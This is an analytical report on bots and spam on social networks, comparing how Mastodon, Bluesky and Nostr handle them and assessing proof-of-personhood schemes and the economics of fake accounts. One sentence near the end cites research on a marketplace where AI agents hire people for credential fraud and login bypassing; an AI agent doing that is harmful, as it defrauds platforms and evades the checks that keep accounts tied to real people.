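Platforms are adding more login walls, API limits and scraping blocks, and they cite bots as a reason for each. Reddit is blocking free routes to its data while selling access to companies that sign a contract. Platforms' exclusive control of advertising data has changed less. Reddit and Meta raised their ad revenue in 2026 while keeping most of what they know about users to themselves. Bots probably make that data more valuable, because it helps a platform work out which accounts are worth showing ads to.

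Of the barriers that keep users on a platform, control over their contact lists is the most likely to fall, mainly because some laws now press platforms to connect with rivals or let users take their data with them. Bots may weaken this barrier a little, but no large platform has responded to an excess of bots by letting users take their contacts elsewhere.

In July 2025, Instagram voluntarily began letting search engines index public posts from professional accounts, most of which had been hard to find through Google. It probably wanted more visitors from search, which Reddit is losing. Opening its pages can help a platform that gets few visitors this way, but a platform that has long depended on them has less reason to stay open as they disappear.

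## Whether federated networks cope better with bots

Some networks already let people leave a company's service and keep their contacts. Step 4 of the claim predicts that these open networks will gain users as bots fill the closed platforms, which makes most sense if open networks keep bots out better. Whether they do depends on who handles a post between its author and its reader, since anyone who handles it may be able to stop it.

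### One post, three routes

Suppose Ana posts that her local bakery is closing, and Ben, who follows her, reads the post.

Mastodon sends the post using ActivityPub, a web standard that also connects many smaller services in what users call the fediverse. Ana and Ben have accounts on different servers, each with its own administrator. When Ben followed Ana, his server sent hers a request for her future posts.

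1. Ana's server saves the post and looks up which other servers have followers of hers.
2. It delivers a copy to the inbox of each of those servers, which is simply a web address for incoming messages.
3. Ben's server checks that the message is genuine, stores its own copy and adds it to Ben's feed in order of time.

If Ben replies, his server notifies Ana's but not necessarily every server that has a copy of the post, so people on different servers can see different replies under it. Threads, Meta's text app, is partly connected to this system, because its users can choose to send their posts to followers on Mastodon.

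Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, which *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Most of the paper's authors worked for Bluesky.

1. Ana's post goes into her repository, a public record of everything she has posted, liked or followed. A personal data server stores the repository and signs each change with her cryptographic key.
2. A relay collects changes from all the personal data servers and merges them into one public stream.
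3. Separate services read the stream. Labelers attach tags such as "spam", and feed generators choose posts for particular feeds.
4. An index of the whole network, called an App View, assembles Ben's feed and applies the labels, and his app shows him the result.

Nostr has the fewest parts. Ana's app signs the post with a private key that only she holds and sends it to several relays, which in Nostr are servers that store messages but don't pass them to one another. Ben's app asks his relays for anything signed by Ana, so he sees the post only if he and Ana share a relay. Kleppmann and colleagues quote Nostr's creator as writing that "there are no guarantees of anything".

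### Who can stop a bot, and what it costs everyone else

On Mastodon, the administrator of the bot's own server can delete the account. Administrators of other servers can block the account or its whole server. A full block ends all communication between the two servers, so blocking a server of 2,000 accounts to stop 20 bots also cuts off the other 1,980. A milder "limit" hides a server's posts from anyone who doesn't already follow the author. *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023), a guide from the Mastodon server Sunny Garden, says that administrators can lift a limit later with no lasting harm to the connections.

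Shared blocklists save a lot of duplicated work. If 500 servers are sending spam and 10,000 others each review all 500, administrators make 5 million decisions. With a shared list, a few people make 500 decisions and the rest import the results. But a mistake on the list spreads to everyone who imports it. Closing registration or approving each new member by hand prevents many bot accounts, but both turn away newcomers, and manual approval gives the administrator applications to read.

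On Bluesky, the data server can delete a bot's account, the relay can drop high-volume spam, and the App View can refuse to show the bot's posts. Most spam labels come from the company's own moderation service, which every user gets by default. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, found that the median time between a post's creation and its spam label in 2025 was 1.7 seconds, so software almost certainly applied most of these labels. The app hides posts labeled as spam by default. Anyone can run a labeler, but its labels affect only the people who subscribe to it.

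Nearly all Bluesky accounts are on the company's own servers. bskycheck's *Bluesky this week, Nov 9* (2026), which counts activity in the public stream, lists seven large independent hosts with about 256,000 accounts, roughly half a percent of the network. A bot on Bluesky therefore faces something close to a central moderator. The design mainly protects users against that moderator, because they can move to another host and keep their followers, as *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) explains. A Mastodon user who moves gets a new username, leaves old replies behind and needs the old server's cooperation to keep followers.

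On Nostr, a relay can block a key, but the bot's operator can create a new key for free or use another relay. Some relays charge a fee to post or require the sender's device to solve a small computing puzzle. This is almost no burden for one person but a considerable one for a spammer sending a million messages. Readers can also set their apps to show only people whom their own contacts follow. Both the posting requirements and the contact filter hide some strangers a reader might have liked.

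| Network | Who can stop a bot | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | Its own server's administrator, or each receiving server's | Contact with everyone on a blocked server |
| Bluesky | Mainly the company, plus any labelers a reader picks | Most of their audience, if the company removes them by mistake |
| Nostr | Each relay, for its own users | Free posting, or messages from strangers |

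### The February 2024 spam wave

A spam attack that began on February 16, 2024 exposed a major weakness in Mastodon's design. Sunny Garden (2024) reported that it lasted almost a week and appeared to come from a group of Japanese youngsters who had fallen out with another group on Discord. Their scripts created accounts with random names on servers that let anyone join, many of them small and unmonitored. The servers ran Mastodon or Misskey, another program that uses ActivityPub.

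Earlier attackers had targeted the large servers. In May 2023, cryptocurrency spam led several large Mastodon communities to temporarily stop accepting new members, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Mastodon's own team runs some of those servers and could fight off attacks itself. CXOToday's *fediverse open to cyberattacks too* reported that when the spammers moved to small and even abandoned servers, nobody there deleted the accounts. Administrators of the servers that received the spam had to block it one account or one server at a time.

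Most users probably never saw the spam. *Spammy Saturday* (Smith, 2024) mentions an informal poll in which 6% of about a thousand respondents had received it, though those who did, including Smith, got a lot. The poll is weak evidence because the respondents were not a random sample. A low figure is plausible, however, because the spammers had no followers and could reach only people they mentioned by name.

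Mastodon responded by closing registration by default on newly installed servers. Renaud Chaput, its chief technology officer, said that opening a server fully "needs to be a careful decision by the admin", according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. The update also switches an open server to manual approval of new members if no moderator has been active for a week. Neither change could help servers whose owners never installed the update. On October 8, 2024, spammers attacked again, apparently with the same script, according to *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) by IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports fediverse moderators.

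Closed registration doesn't stop an attacker who takes over existing accounts. In October 2026, a large number of hijacked accounts on TechHub, a Mastodon server, sent spam. Hof (2026) explains in *Fediverse Report* that the administrators couldn't ban them all because they belonged to real members. That month, a flaw in PHP, a common programming language for websites, also forced urgent repairs, and some servers shut down temporarily. Most of the people doing this work are volunteers.

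### Free accounts and short reach

In a Sybil attack, one operator creates many false identities to gain influence or money. Open networks make this easy. A large company can ask for a phone number and compare a new account's device and connection with billions of others, while a volunteer running a server with 300 members has almost no data for comparison. An attacker can also set up a whole server and fill it with any number of accounts, though other administrators can then block them all at once. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues found 66.9 million identities in the network's main directory, more than the 48 million accounts that bskycheck counts. The difference probably includes deleted accounts, removed spam and developers' tests, but it gives some idea of how freely people and programs can create identities.

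Charging for accounts makes bots more expensive to run. Farcaster, a network that records identities on a blockchain, charged users about $5 a year for storage in 2024. At that price, 100,000 false accounts would cost about $500,000 a year, while on Nostr they would be free. The fee also deters people who only want to look around. A server could instead require a personhood check, but its members would lose some privacy.

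Large numbers of bots achieve less on federated networks than on X or Facebook. A Mastodon home feed shows posts from accounts the reader follows, in order of time, so 10,000 bots liking one another's posts can't push anything into it. Bluesky is more exposed, because one of its standard feeds recommends popular posts and fake likes can make a post look popular. Readers can avoid that feed by choosing another, such as one built from 500 hand-picked accounts, where a bot's posts appear only if a curator has added the bot. Neither network shares advertising revenue with people who post, so the "impression zombies" that fill replies on X would earn no ad revenue there.

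Small size may protect these networks as much as their design does. Suppose one reader in 100,000 falls for a scam and loses $500. Reaching all 1.3 million monthly users of the fediverse would earn the scammer $6,500. Reaching Meta's 3.64 billion daily users would earn $18 million, enough to justify months of work on evading detection. If open networks grew a hundredfold, they would attract more determined spammers, and their record so far is weak evidence of how well volunteers would cope.

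### What researchers have counted

The best bot count for Mastodon uses data that is more than three years old. Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, collected 219,577 public posts from 50 servers between March and June 2023. Mastodon users can mark an account as a bot in its profile, and 19.4% of the posts came from accounts marked this way. These were 7.5% of the accounts, but on average they posted about three times as often as the others. On one server devoted to cryptocurrency, 46% of posts came from marked bots.

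The true share of automated posts was higher, because spammers have no reason to declare their accounts as bots. But many declared bots are useful, such as those that post weather warnings or headlines, and people chose to follow them. If 19.4% is typical, Mastodon carried a larger share of openly automated posts in 2023 than many people would guess for a network with a reputation for being human.

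Each Mastodon server sets its own rules for bots. In the same sample, 13 of the 50 servers banned them, yet all 50 carried posts from declared bots. Some of those posts had probably arrived from other servers, where the ban didn't apply. Bin Zia and colleagues also tested whether small servers could detect bots themselves. They trained a separate model for each server on 128 labeled posts, and the models averaged 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When servers with similar posts shared what their models had learned, without sharing the posts, the average rose to 0.73, but a detector of this quality would still make many mistakes.

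Bluesky also allows bots. Its developer guidelines ask developers to limit their bots' replies, likes and reposts to people who have tagged the bot, and its "Be Authentic" rules prohibit spam networks, impersonation and coordinated manipulation. Bluesky (2026) reported removing 2.08 million accounts in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and receiving 2.49 million reports of spam, a quarter of all reports. As with Facebook's removals, these totals don't show what share of accounts are bots. User reports per active user fell by half during the year. Bluesky attributes the fall partly to clearing a backlog and partly to hiring more staff in May to work on bots and spam.

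Bluesky's labels are public, so outsiders can audit them, which nobody can do with Meta's. Singh and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 randomly sampled posts to be harmful, and Bluesky had labeled only 6 of those. They tested for sexual, violent and abusive posts but not spam. They also found that 99% of the posts labeled as spam were replies, which is where spammers on X concentrate too.

AI-written posts are harder to assess. GPTZero's *AI Vision* page lists neither Bluesky nor Mastodon among the services the company scans or plans to scan. Pearl (2026), in *Bluesky Gets a Midterms Bump, Ships Pronouns-in-Bios Feature*, reports that spam is rare on Bluesky and that users who would rather avoid AI-made posts see almost none. That is one journalist's impression, and detector results on LinkedIn suggest that readers miss a good deal of AI writing. Open networks may well have fewer AI-written posts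 than X, but nobody has measured the two in a comparable way.

### How many people use them, and who pays

| Network | Active users | What the figure counts | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fediverse, mostly Mastodon | About 1.3 million a month, October 2026 | Users of the servers tracked by FediDB, a statistics site | Donations, grants and administrators' own money |
| Bluesky | 1.43 million a day, early December 2026 | Accounts that posted, liked, followed or took another public action | Venture capital |
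| Threads | 150 million a day, October 2025 | Users, as reported by Meta | Advertising |

Hubert (2026) noted the fediverse figure and complained that FediDB shows only the last 30 days, which makes long-term growth hard to follow. The Bluesky figure, from bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*, leaves out people who only read. Including them may roughly double it, since Pearl cites a report of about 3 million daily users on phones in July. Threads would still have about 50 times as many daily users.

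Bluesky's audience is much smaller than its total of 48 million accounts. In a random sample of 42,692 accounts, bskycheck found that 11.8% had been active in the past 30 days and 57.2% had never posted. The sample came from a list of 20.8 million accounts, so the shares may differ somewhat for the whole network. Some of the accounts that had never posted may be dormant bots, but people also sign up and leave, or read without posting.

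Money is scarce on the fediverse. *August 2026 Donation Report* (2026) gives the accounts of Owl Owl, an Estonian company that runs a Mastodon server and several other services. Owl Owl received €115 in donations that month, had costs of €687.53, and paid the remaining €572.53 itself. Servers like this have no advertising income for bots to reduce, so step 3 of the claim does not apply to them. They still pay to store what bots post, and volunteers have to remove it.

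Bluesky sells custom web addresses to users and has raised money from investors, including $15 million in October 2024. Other companies have begun to sell advertising on its network. *Last Week in Bluesky* (2025), a newsletter, reported that Graze, a tool for building custom feeds, planned to let feed owners sell sponsored posts in exchange for a cut of the sales. If this grows, feed owners will have to persuade advertisers that their readers are human.

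### Whether bots drive people to open networks

Open networks have mostly grown after political events and decisions by Elon Musk. If bots were pushing people out of closed platforms, open networks should have grown when the number of bots increased.

Mastodon gained more than 2 million active users in the 31 days after Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, according to a passage in *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026) that *Mastodon 5* (Tsai, 2026) quotes. The purchase closed on October 27, 2022, so those 31 days ended three days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the newcomers soon left. Mastodon had about 1.1 million active users by the summer of 2023, when a second, smaller wave arrived because Twitter had begun requiring visitors to log in and limiting how many posts people could read. Birchler finds a slow, steady decline since then.

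Bots may have helped cause that second wave. Musk blamed the limits on "extreme levels of data scraping", and the limits then drove some people to Mastodon. This supports a weak version of step 4, but these bots were copying posts rather than writing them, and most of the people who tried Mastodon didn't stay.

Bluesky's growth followed a similar pattern. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) links its surge to the end of invitation-only sign-up, the launch of "starter packs" that let newcomers follow a whole group at once, Brazil's ban on X from August to October 2024, and departures from X after the US election that November. Monthly active users peaked at 15.12 million and had fallen below 5 million a year later, according to the forum post *Bluesky falls below 5 million monthly active users, marking a 67% decline*, citing a public tracker.

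Bots arrived on Bluesky after human users did. By January 2025, *Last Week in Bluesky* reported a large increase in bot and spam accounts, including romance scams, content farms, Russian disinformation and accounts posing as defenders of the Democratic Party. Bluesky's staff eventually contained the wave, but the newsletter expected the relief to be temporary.

The first half of 2026 is a better test of whether AI posts drive people to Bluesky. Between the start of the year and July, the share of posts on the closed platforms that GPTZero flagged as AI-written roughly doubled. Yet Bluesky had 25.6% fewer daily users on phones in July than a year earlier, according to the report that Pearl cites. Some people may have moved to Bluesky because of AI posts, but too few to reverse the decline.

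Toni Schneider, Bluesky's chief executive, said that posts and likes had doubled around the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. bskycheck's *Bluesky this week, Nov 2* (2026) shows likes rising from 24.4 million on Tuesday to 44.1 million on Wednesday, and posts rising by a third, from 3.6 million to 4.8 million. It uses UTC days, which put most of US election night on Wednesday, so its figures needn't match Schneider's. By Thursday, likes had fallen back to 28 million.

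The election mostly brought existing users back for a night. About 19,700 accounts joined per day that week, only slightly more than the 18,233 that joined on a Saturday ten days before the vote (bskycheck, *Bluesky in numbers, Oct 24, 2026*, 2026). Sign-ups rose to about 23,400 a day around the end of November, with no comparable event to explain the increase. Some of those new accounts could be bots.

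Network effects also pull people back to centralized platforms. In October, Birchler quoted the technology writer M.G. Siegler on journalists who were returning to X, mostly reluctantly, because their businesses depended on it.

### Laws that require connection

Laws could loosen the large platforms' hold on users' contacts whether or not bots do. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires very large "gatekeeper" companies to let users transfer their data to other services, continuously and in real time. It also requires the messaging services it covers, such as WhatsApp, to connect with rivals that ask. In November 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with people on two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket.

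The connection duty covers only messages, so Facebook doesn't have to exchange public posts with Mastodon. The act instructed the European Commission to consider, in a review due by May 2026, extending the duty to social networks. The Social Web Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes ActivityPub, sent proposals on privacy and moderation to the Commission's consultation, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The foundation's funders include Meta and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency.

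Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a starting date of July 1, 2026, goes further. It requires social media companies to let users move their data, including their connections to other people, to a competing service, and to support open protocols that services can use to share it.

A duty to connect could also bring the problems of February 2024 to the large platforms. If Facebook had to accept posts from any server, a spammer could rent one for a few dollars and start posting. The EU act therefore lets gatekeepers take security measures against services that ask to connect, if they are necessary and proportionate. A gatekeeper that doesn't want to connect could cite the same risk to justify refusing.

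Other rules make open networks harder to run. Hof argues in a December report that the proposed EU KIDS Act, a child-safety law, treats every network as if one operator controlled its hosting, sign-up, apps and algorithm. No single operator controls all of these on the fediverse, so Hof believes the fediverse couldn't comply. Bluesky has already had trouble with age checks in the United States. It blocked all of Mississippi in August 2025 because it hadn't built the system a new law required. It readmitted adults in December, after months of work on similar systems elsewhere.

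## Checking that an account belongs to a person

The kind of age check that led Bluesky to block Mississippi can show that a user is old enough, but not that the user has only one account. The available checks establish at least five different facts about users, so a platform that wants to keep bots out has to decide which one it needs.

| What the platform learns | An example | What it still doesn't know |
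|---|---|---|
| A living person is present | X asks for a selfie video | Whether that person runs 50 other accounts |
| The person is unique | World compares an iris scan with its earlier ones | The person's name or age |
| The person's legal identity | LinkedIn accepts a passport with a chip | Who will use the account tomorrow |
| The person's age | Reddit checks that a British user is an adult | Whether the same adult has already passed |
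| A person wrote the content | Pangram's detector scores a post | Who runs the account that posted it |

Suppose Vera, a 40-year-old marketer, runs 30 accounts that post text from a chatbot. She can pass a selfie check and an age check on all 30, because both check only the person holding the phone. A uniqueness check would limit her to one account, as would a passport check if the platform refused to accept the same passport twice. But that account could still post the chatbot's text, with a badge beside her real name. Conversely, if a bot copied other people's posts, an AI-text detector would correctly classify the text as human-written, even though no person runs the account.

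Real names haven't kept AI writing off LinkedIn, which has the highest AI-written share of the platforms measured.

### Personhood credentials

A check for uniqueness would seem to require a list of everyone's names or faces. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a way to do most of it without telling the platform who anyone is. The paper's lead writers worked at OpenAI, Harvard and Microsoft. It works like this:

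1. A person enrolls with an issuer, such as a government office, and offers evidence that software can't easily fake from a distance, such as a passport or an appearance in person.
2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then issues one. The person keeps it on a phone.
3. When the person signs up for a site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true and nothing more. Here the statement is "I hold a valid credential from this issuer."
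4. The phone also sends a code that is different for every site.
5. The site checks whether an account already uses that code. If not, it lets the person in.

The codes do most of the work. One common way to make them is to have the phone combine a secret number, which never leaves it, with the name of the site:

code = f(secret, site name)

The function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the secret gives the code "a41f" on Reddit and "09cc" on X (real codes are much longer). If the same person tries to open a second Reddit account, the phone will produce "a41f" again, and Reddit will recognize it. The proof also confirms that the phone used the secret belonging to the credential, so the person can't invent a new code. Reddit and X can't link "a41f" to "09cc" by comparing their lists. Adler and colleagues require the codes to stay unlinkable even if the sites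 and the issuer work together.

A site could allow each person three accounts instead of one, perhaps for work, family and an anonymous hobby. It can also enforce a ban, because someone who returns with the same credential will produce the same code.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, so someone could open five accounts on a site that accepts five issuers. Adler and colleagues prefer this to a single worldwide issuer, which would enroll everyone and could shut anyone out. A few accounts per person is still far fewer than a bot operator needs.

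The scheme depends on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break strong cryptography. Adler and colleagues judged in 2024 that it could do neither. Issuers will have to keep the cryptography up to date so that AI remains unable to break it.

### World's iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman cofounded, is the best-known attempt to check worldwide that each person enrolls only once. Its device, the Orb, is about the size of a football and photographs a person's face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of people already enrolled. If there is no match, the person gets a World ID. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes an explanation that the code is encrypted and sent to three outside organizations, which can compare it together although none can read the data.

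World has added a way to check that the person using an ID is the one who enrolled. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that on Zoom, it compares the face picture from the Orb, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the caller's picture. One check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. Someone else could presumably use the computer before the check expires.

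Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported about 17.9 million World sign-ups in April, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 18 million in June. That is about 1.8% of World's target of 1 billion. Even if every World member already used Facebook, requiring an Orb scan there now would lock out more than 99% of the people who use Meta's apps each day.

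Most of World's partners aren't social platforms. Zoom uses World ID to guard against deepfakes, DocuSign is testing it for signatures, and Okta and Vercel are working with World on proof that a human approved an AI system's actions. Tinder, where a fake profile can do a lot of harm, is extending a Japanese pilot to the United States. Some early customers have a financial interest in World. The investment firm Pantera Capital is a design partner for the Zoom product and led a purchase of World's cryptocurrency in July. Bain Capital is also a design partner, and its crypto arm has bought the currency twice.

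That July sale raised $52 million, and the buyers can't resell for 12 months (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). A month earlier, World's parent company, Tools for Humanity, had told staff about layoffs. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reported that the company was believed to employ more than 500 people, had not said how many jobs it would cut, and had struggled to show how the Orb could bring in steady revenue. By October the currency had lost about 95% of its peak value.

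World has paid people in its cryptocurrency to enroll. In a December 2024 pilot, people got about $91 worth for registering a passport and roughly double that for an Orb scan, Biometric Update reported. Several authorities have ruled that people paid this way weren't consenting freely.

| Place | Date | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning faces and irises |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Delete the biometric data collected there |
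| Colombia | October 2025 | Close data-processing operations |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Stop processing biometric data |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Stop scanning and delete 1.2 million iris scans |

Payment was a ground for the orders in Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of images "unnecessary and excessive". World told DL News that it disagreed with the Colombian decision. Kenya's data protection regulator has since confirmed that World's parent company complied with its orders.

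Orders to delete data are a problem for any system of this kind, because the system has to keep something derived from a person's first scan to recognize them if they try to enroll again. If World erased every trace of the 1.2 million Thai scans, it could no longer tell whether those people had enrolled before.

### Wallets, passports and phones

Governments already know who most of their citizens are, so they could issue credentials without scanning anyone's eyes. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes building on the EU's digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds an identity issued by the state. The wallet's owner would regularly receive tokens, and a browser would present one to show that a person vouches for that browser. World also accepts passports for one of its lower levels of proof. Passports can fail to show that each account belongs to a different person, because someone with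 two nationalities may have two passports.

Most platforms still rely on phone verification. A texted code shows that the user can receive messages at some number, but numbers are cheap to rent for a few minutes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers built the index, reported average prices of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The average was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

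Prices also vary by platform. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives $0.08 for a Facebook account, $0.10 for X, $0.11 for LinkedIn and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Other people can see a WhatsApp user's phone number, so a scammer may need a number from a believable country, whereas Facebook users don't see the number someone signed up with.

A spammer can pay even less by reusing a number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older published prices of $0.14 to $0.42 per SIM card. If one card verifies five accounts, it costs 3 to 8 cents per account. Solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) and buying an email address added about half a cent. A platform could allow only one account per number, but that would cause problems for families who share a phone. Google limits how often a single device can verify accounts, and suggests on its help page that people who reach the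 limit borrow a friend's or relative's device.

Face ID, Touch ID and passkeys (login keys stored on a device) are quicker and more private. The phone compares a face or fingerprint with the one its owner set up, then sends the site only confirmation that the check succeeded. The site therefore can't detect whether the same face has unlocked 50 accounts.

### What X, Reddit and LinkedIn ask for

X introduced liveness checks in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that suspected bot accounts must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead. X applies the check only if its systems "flag your account for unusual or automated-looking activity", according to a notice quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026).

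Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users but misses bots that avoid suspicion. The check also lets people whom X has wrongly flagged clear themselves quickly, which would have helped the users whose accounts X suspended by mistake in March.

The check is weaker against an operator who has a person available to complete it. A worker who earned $3 an hour and passed one check every 30 seconds would complete 120 an hour, at 2.5 cents each. X could catch a recurring face by comparing selfie videos, but a spammer could avoid sending a video by choosing the fingerprint option. Adler and colleagues also warned in 2024 that AI could fake selfie checks.

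Under a policy announced in March 2026, Reddit puts an "[App]" label on permitted automated accounts and asks only some other accounts to verify that a person runs them (PPC Land, 2026). Steve Huffman, the chief executive, said Reddit would ask for verification in "rare" cases where an account seemed "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit began with Face ID and passkeys and was considering World ID. Huffman prefers outside services that wouldn't tell Reddit who the user is or learn the user's Reddit name.

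Alexis Ohanian, who expects the next generation of social media to be verifiably human, wrote, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors or even lurkers", in a post quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). People on Reddit mostly use invented names, and many joined for that reason. Reddit doesn't forbid AI-written posts, although individual communities may, so a user can pass its check and then paste in a chatbot's text.

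LinkedIn's identity check goes further but is optional. Members with a suitable passport or identity card can verify their identity through Persona, a US company, according to Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* (2026). This makes it harder to pose as a recruiter at a well-known bank.

Persona also checks ages for Reddit in Britain and for Discord and Roblox more widely. These platforms check large numbers of people because of child-safety laws, not because bots have made their feeds worthless. A platform that already runs age checks could extend them to screen for bots fairly cheaply, so these laws may do more than AI to bring about the verified platforms that step 4 of the claim predicts.

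### What a false account is worth

Whether any of these checks deters a spammer depends on what an account earns:

profit = (earnings per day × days before a ban) − cost of opening the account

An account that earns $0.50 a day and lasts 20 days is worth $10. A political campaign might value the same account at $100, because it wants influence and doesn't need the account to pay for itself.

| What the account requires | Cost | Spammer's profit | Campaign's net gain |
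|---|---|---|---|
| A rented phone number | $0.20 | $9.80 | $99.80 |
| A rented personhood credential | $30 | −$20 | $70 |

Requiring a phone number deters neither the spammer nor the campaign. Requiring a credential deters the spammer, but a campaign that wants 1,000 accounts can pay $30,000 and still come out $70,000 ahead by its own estimate. It would also have to find 1,000 people willing to lend their credentials, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

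Faster detection and higher costs reinforce each other. If an account requires a $0.20 phone number, the platform has to ban it within about 10 hours to make it unprofitable, but if it requires a $30 credential, the platform has 60 days. A banned spammer can replace a phone number immediately but has to find another person to replace the credential.

This works only if the $30 buys a single account. Each site sees a different code, so a spammer could use one rented credential on five sites. If each account earns $10, the credential returns $50 and spam is profitable again. A single site that allows three accounts per person has a milder version of this problem, because each account then costs $10 and the spammer breaks even. As with the SIM card shared among five accounts, the spammer spreads one price over several accounts, though the price here is higher.

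Nobody knows yet what it would cost to rent a credential. *Clear Human Web* cites research by Mehta on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud and bypassing logins, at a median price of $25. That price covers different kinds of jobs, so it is only a rough guide. People who enrolled for $100 or so of cryptocurrency might rent out their credentials for less.

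### Fees, invitations and reputation

Platforms can make accounts more expensive without checking who anyone is, most simply by charging for them, as Farcaster did. Musk has given bots as one reason for selling subscriptions on X. In the example, a fee of $8 a month would leave the spammer a $2 profit over the account's 20 days, while a fee of $11 would cause a loss. But many honest users would leave rather than pay $11, especially in poorer countries, and the fee would barely affect a campaign. A fee can also increase what an account earns, since an "impression zombie" on X must pay for verification to collect money.

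Invitation systems take up honest users' time instead of their money. If new members need an invitation from an existing one, the platform can trace who let each bot in, then ban that account and everyone who joined through it. Each member's invitations have to be limited, because even with three each, a spammer who gets one account in can have more than 1,000 after six rounds. But tight limits also slow growth, and Bluesky's user numbers surged after it stopped requiring invitations in 2024.

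A third approach is to make accounts earn trust. A site can hide links from new accounts or give more weight to the votes of people who have posted usefully for a year. This places no burden on established members, but newcomers have to wait. Bot operators can wait too, and a language model can write a year of harmless posts for very little money.

People can also buy accounts that already have a reputation. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of resold YouTube accounts, found 25,404 social media accounts listed on one marketplace, Fameswap, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million. The average was more than $14,000, though a few listings over $1 million inflate it. Actual sales are a better guide, and the 1,590 that disclosed a price totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. That price would deter a spammer who expects to make $10 from an account, but not necessarily a scammer who hopes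 to take thousands of dollars from its followers.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

When the Philippine regulator ordered World to stop, it pointed out that people can change a leaked password but not their irises, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. World replies that it doesn't hold readable scans. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, said that "everything is open source and auditable" (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). Publishing the code lets outsiders check the design, but they would also have to confirm that every Orb runs that code. Forrester notes that privacy advocates find the rules for using the data unclear.

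The objection is weaker for personhood credentials in general, since an issuer can use passports or tax numbers without collecting biometrics. These credentials would also reveal less than the identity documents that many sites already ask users to upload. But they don't stop ordinary tracking, because a site can often recognize someone by their browser, whatever code their phone sends. European regulators are also watching companies other than World. The identity company Yoti withdrew its app from Spain in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data, according to *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026).

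Any verification requirement also excludes people who can't meet it. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. The token scheme in *Clear Human Web* would exclude residents of non-EU countries and anyone without a suitable phone. The usual response is to let anyone have a basic account and require verification only for extras such as wider reach. But this also lets unverified bots stay, and it may lead readers to distrust everyone without a badge, including refugees who had no way to get one.

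Issuers would gain a good deal of power. A government that issues credentials could refuse them to dissidents or revoke them, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Private companies can also become bottlenecks. Persona already handles checks for Reddit, Discord, Roblox and LinkedIn, and Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization, wants users to be able to choose among accredited providers. The group objects partly because a major investor in Persona is the venture firm of Palantir cofounder Peter Thiel. Altman draws similar criticism for his ties to both OpenAI, which makes it easier to fake a person, and World, which sells proof that someone is real.

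Having several issuers is the best answer to this, but it weakens protection against bots. If credentials from four issuers rent for $30 and a fifth issuer's rent for $2, spammers will all use the fifth. A platform would have to drop careless issuers, which gives it power over the people who rely on those issuers.

### Rented credentials and AI agents

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets credentials be used without limit. People at these farms would pass the check and then hand their accounts to software. Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire or that holders prove themselves again at intervals. The gaming platform FACEIT already does something similar. According to its *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ*, players with suspicious accounts must submit a new face scan to show that they are the person who originally verified. This catches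 the buyer of a verified account, but not someone who pays the original owner to come back whenever a check appears. Repeated checks therefore make rented accounts more expensive but don't end the trade, and each check annoys honest users.

AI agents are harder to deal with because a person may have a legitimate reason to hand one an account, such as answering messages or selling a bicycle. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent has no biometric features to check, and that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as software rather than as users. Adler and colleagues suggest letting a person use their credential to vouch for an agent. Nobody would learn the person's name, but if the agent cheated people, the site could stop that person from vouching for other agents. World is developing similar products.

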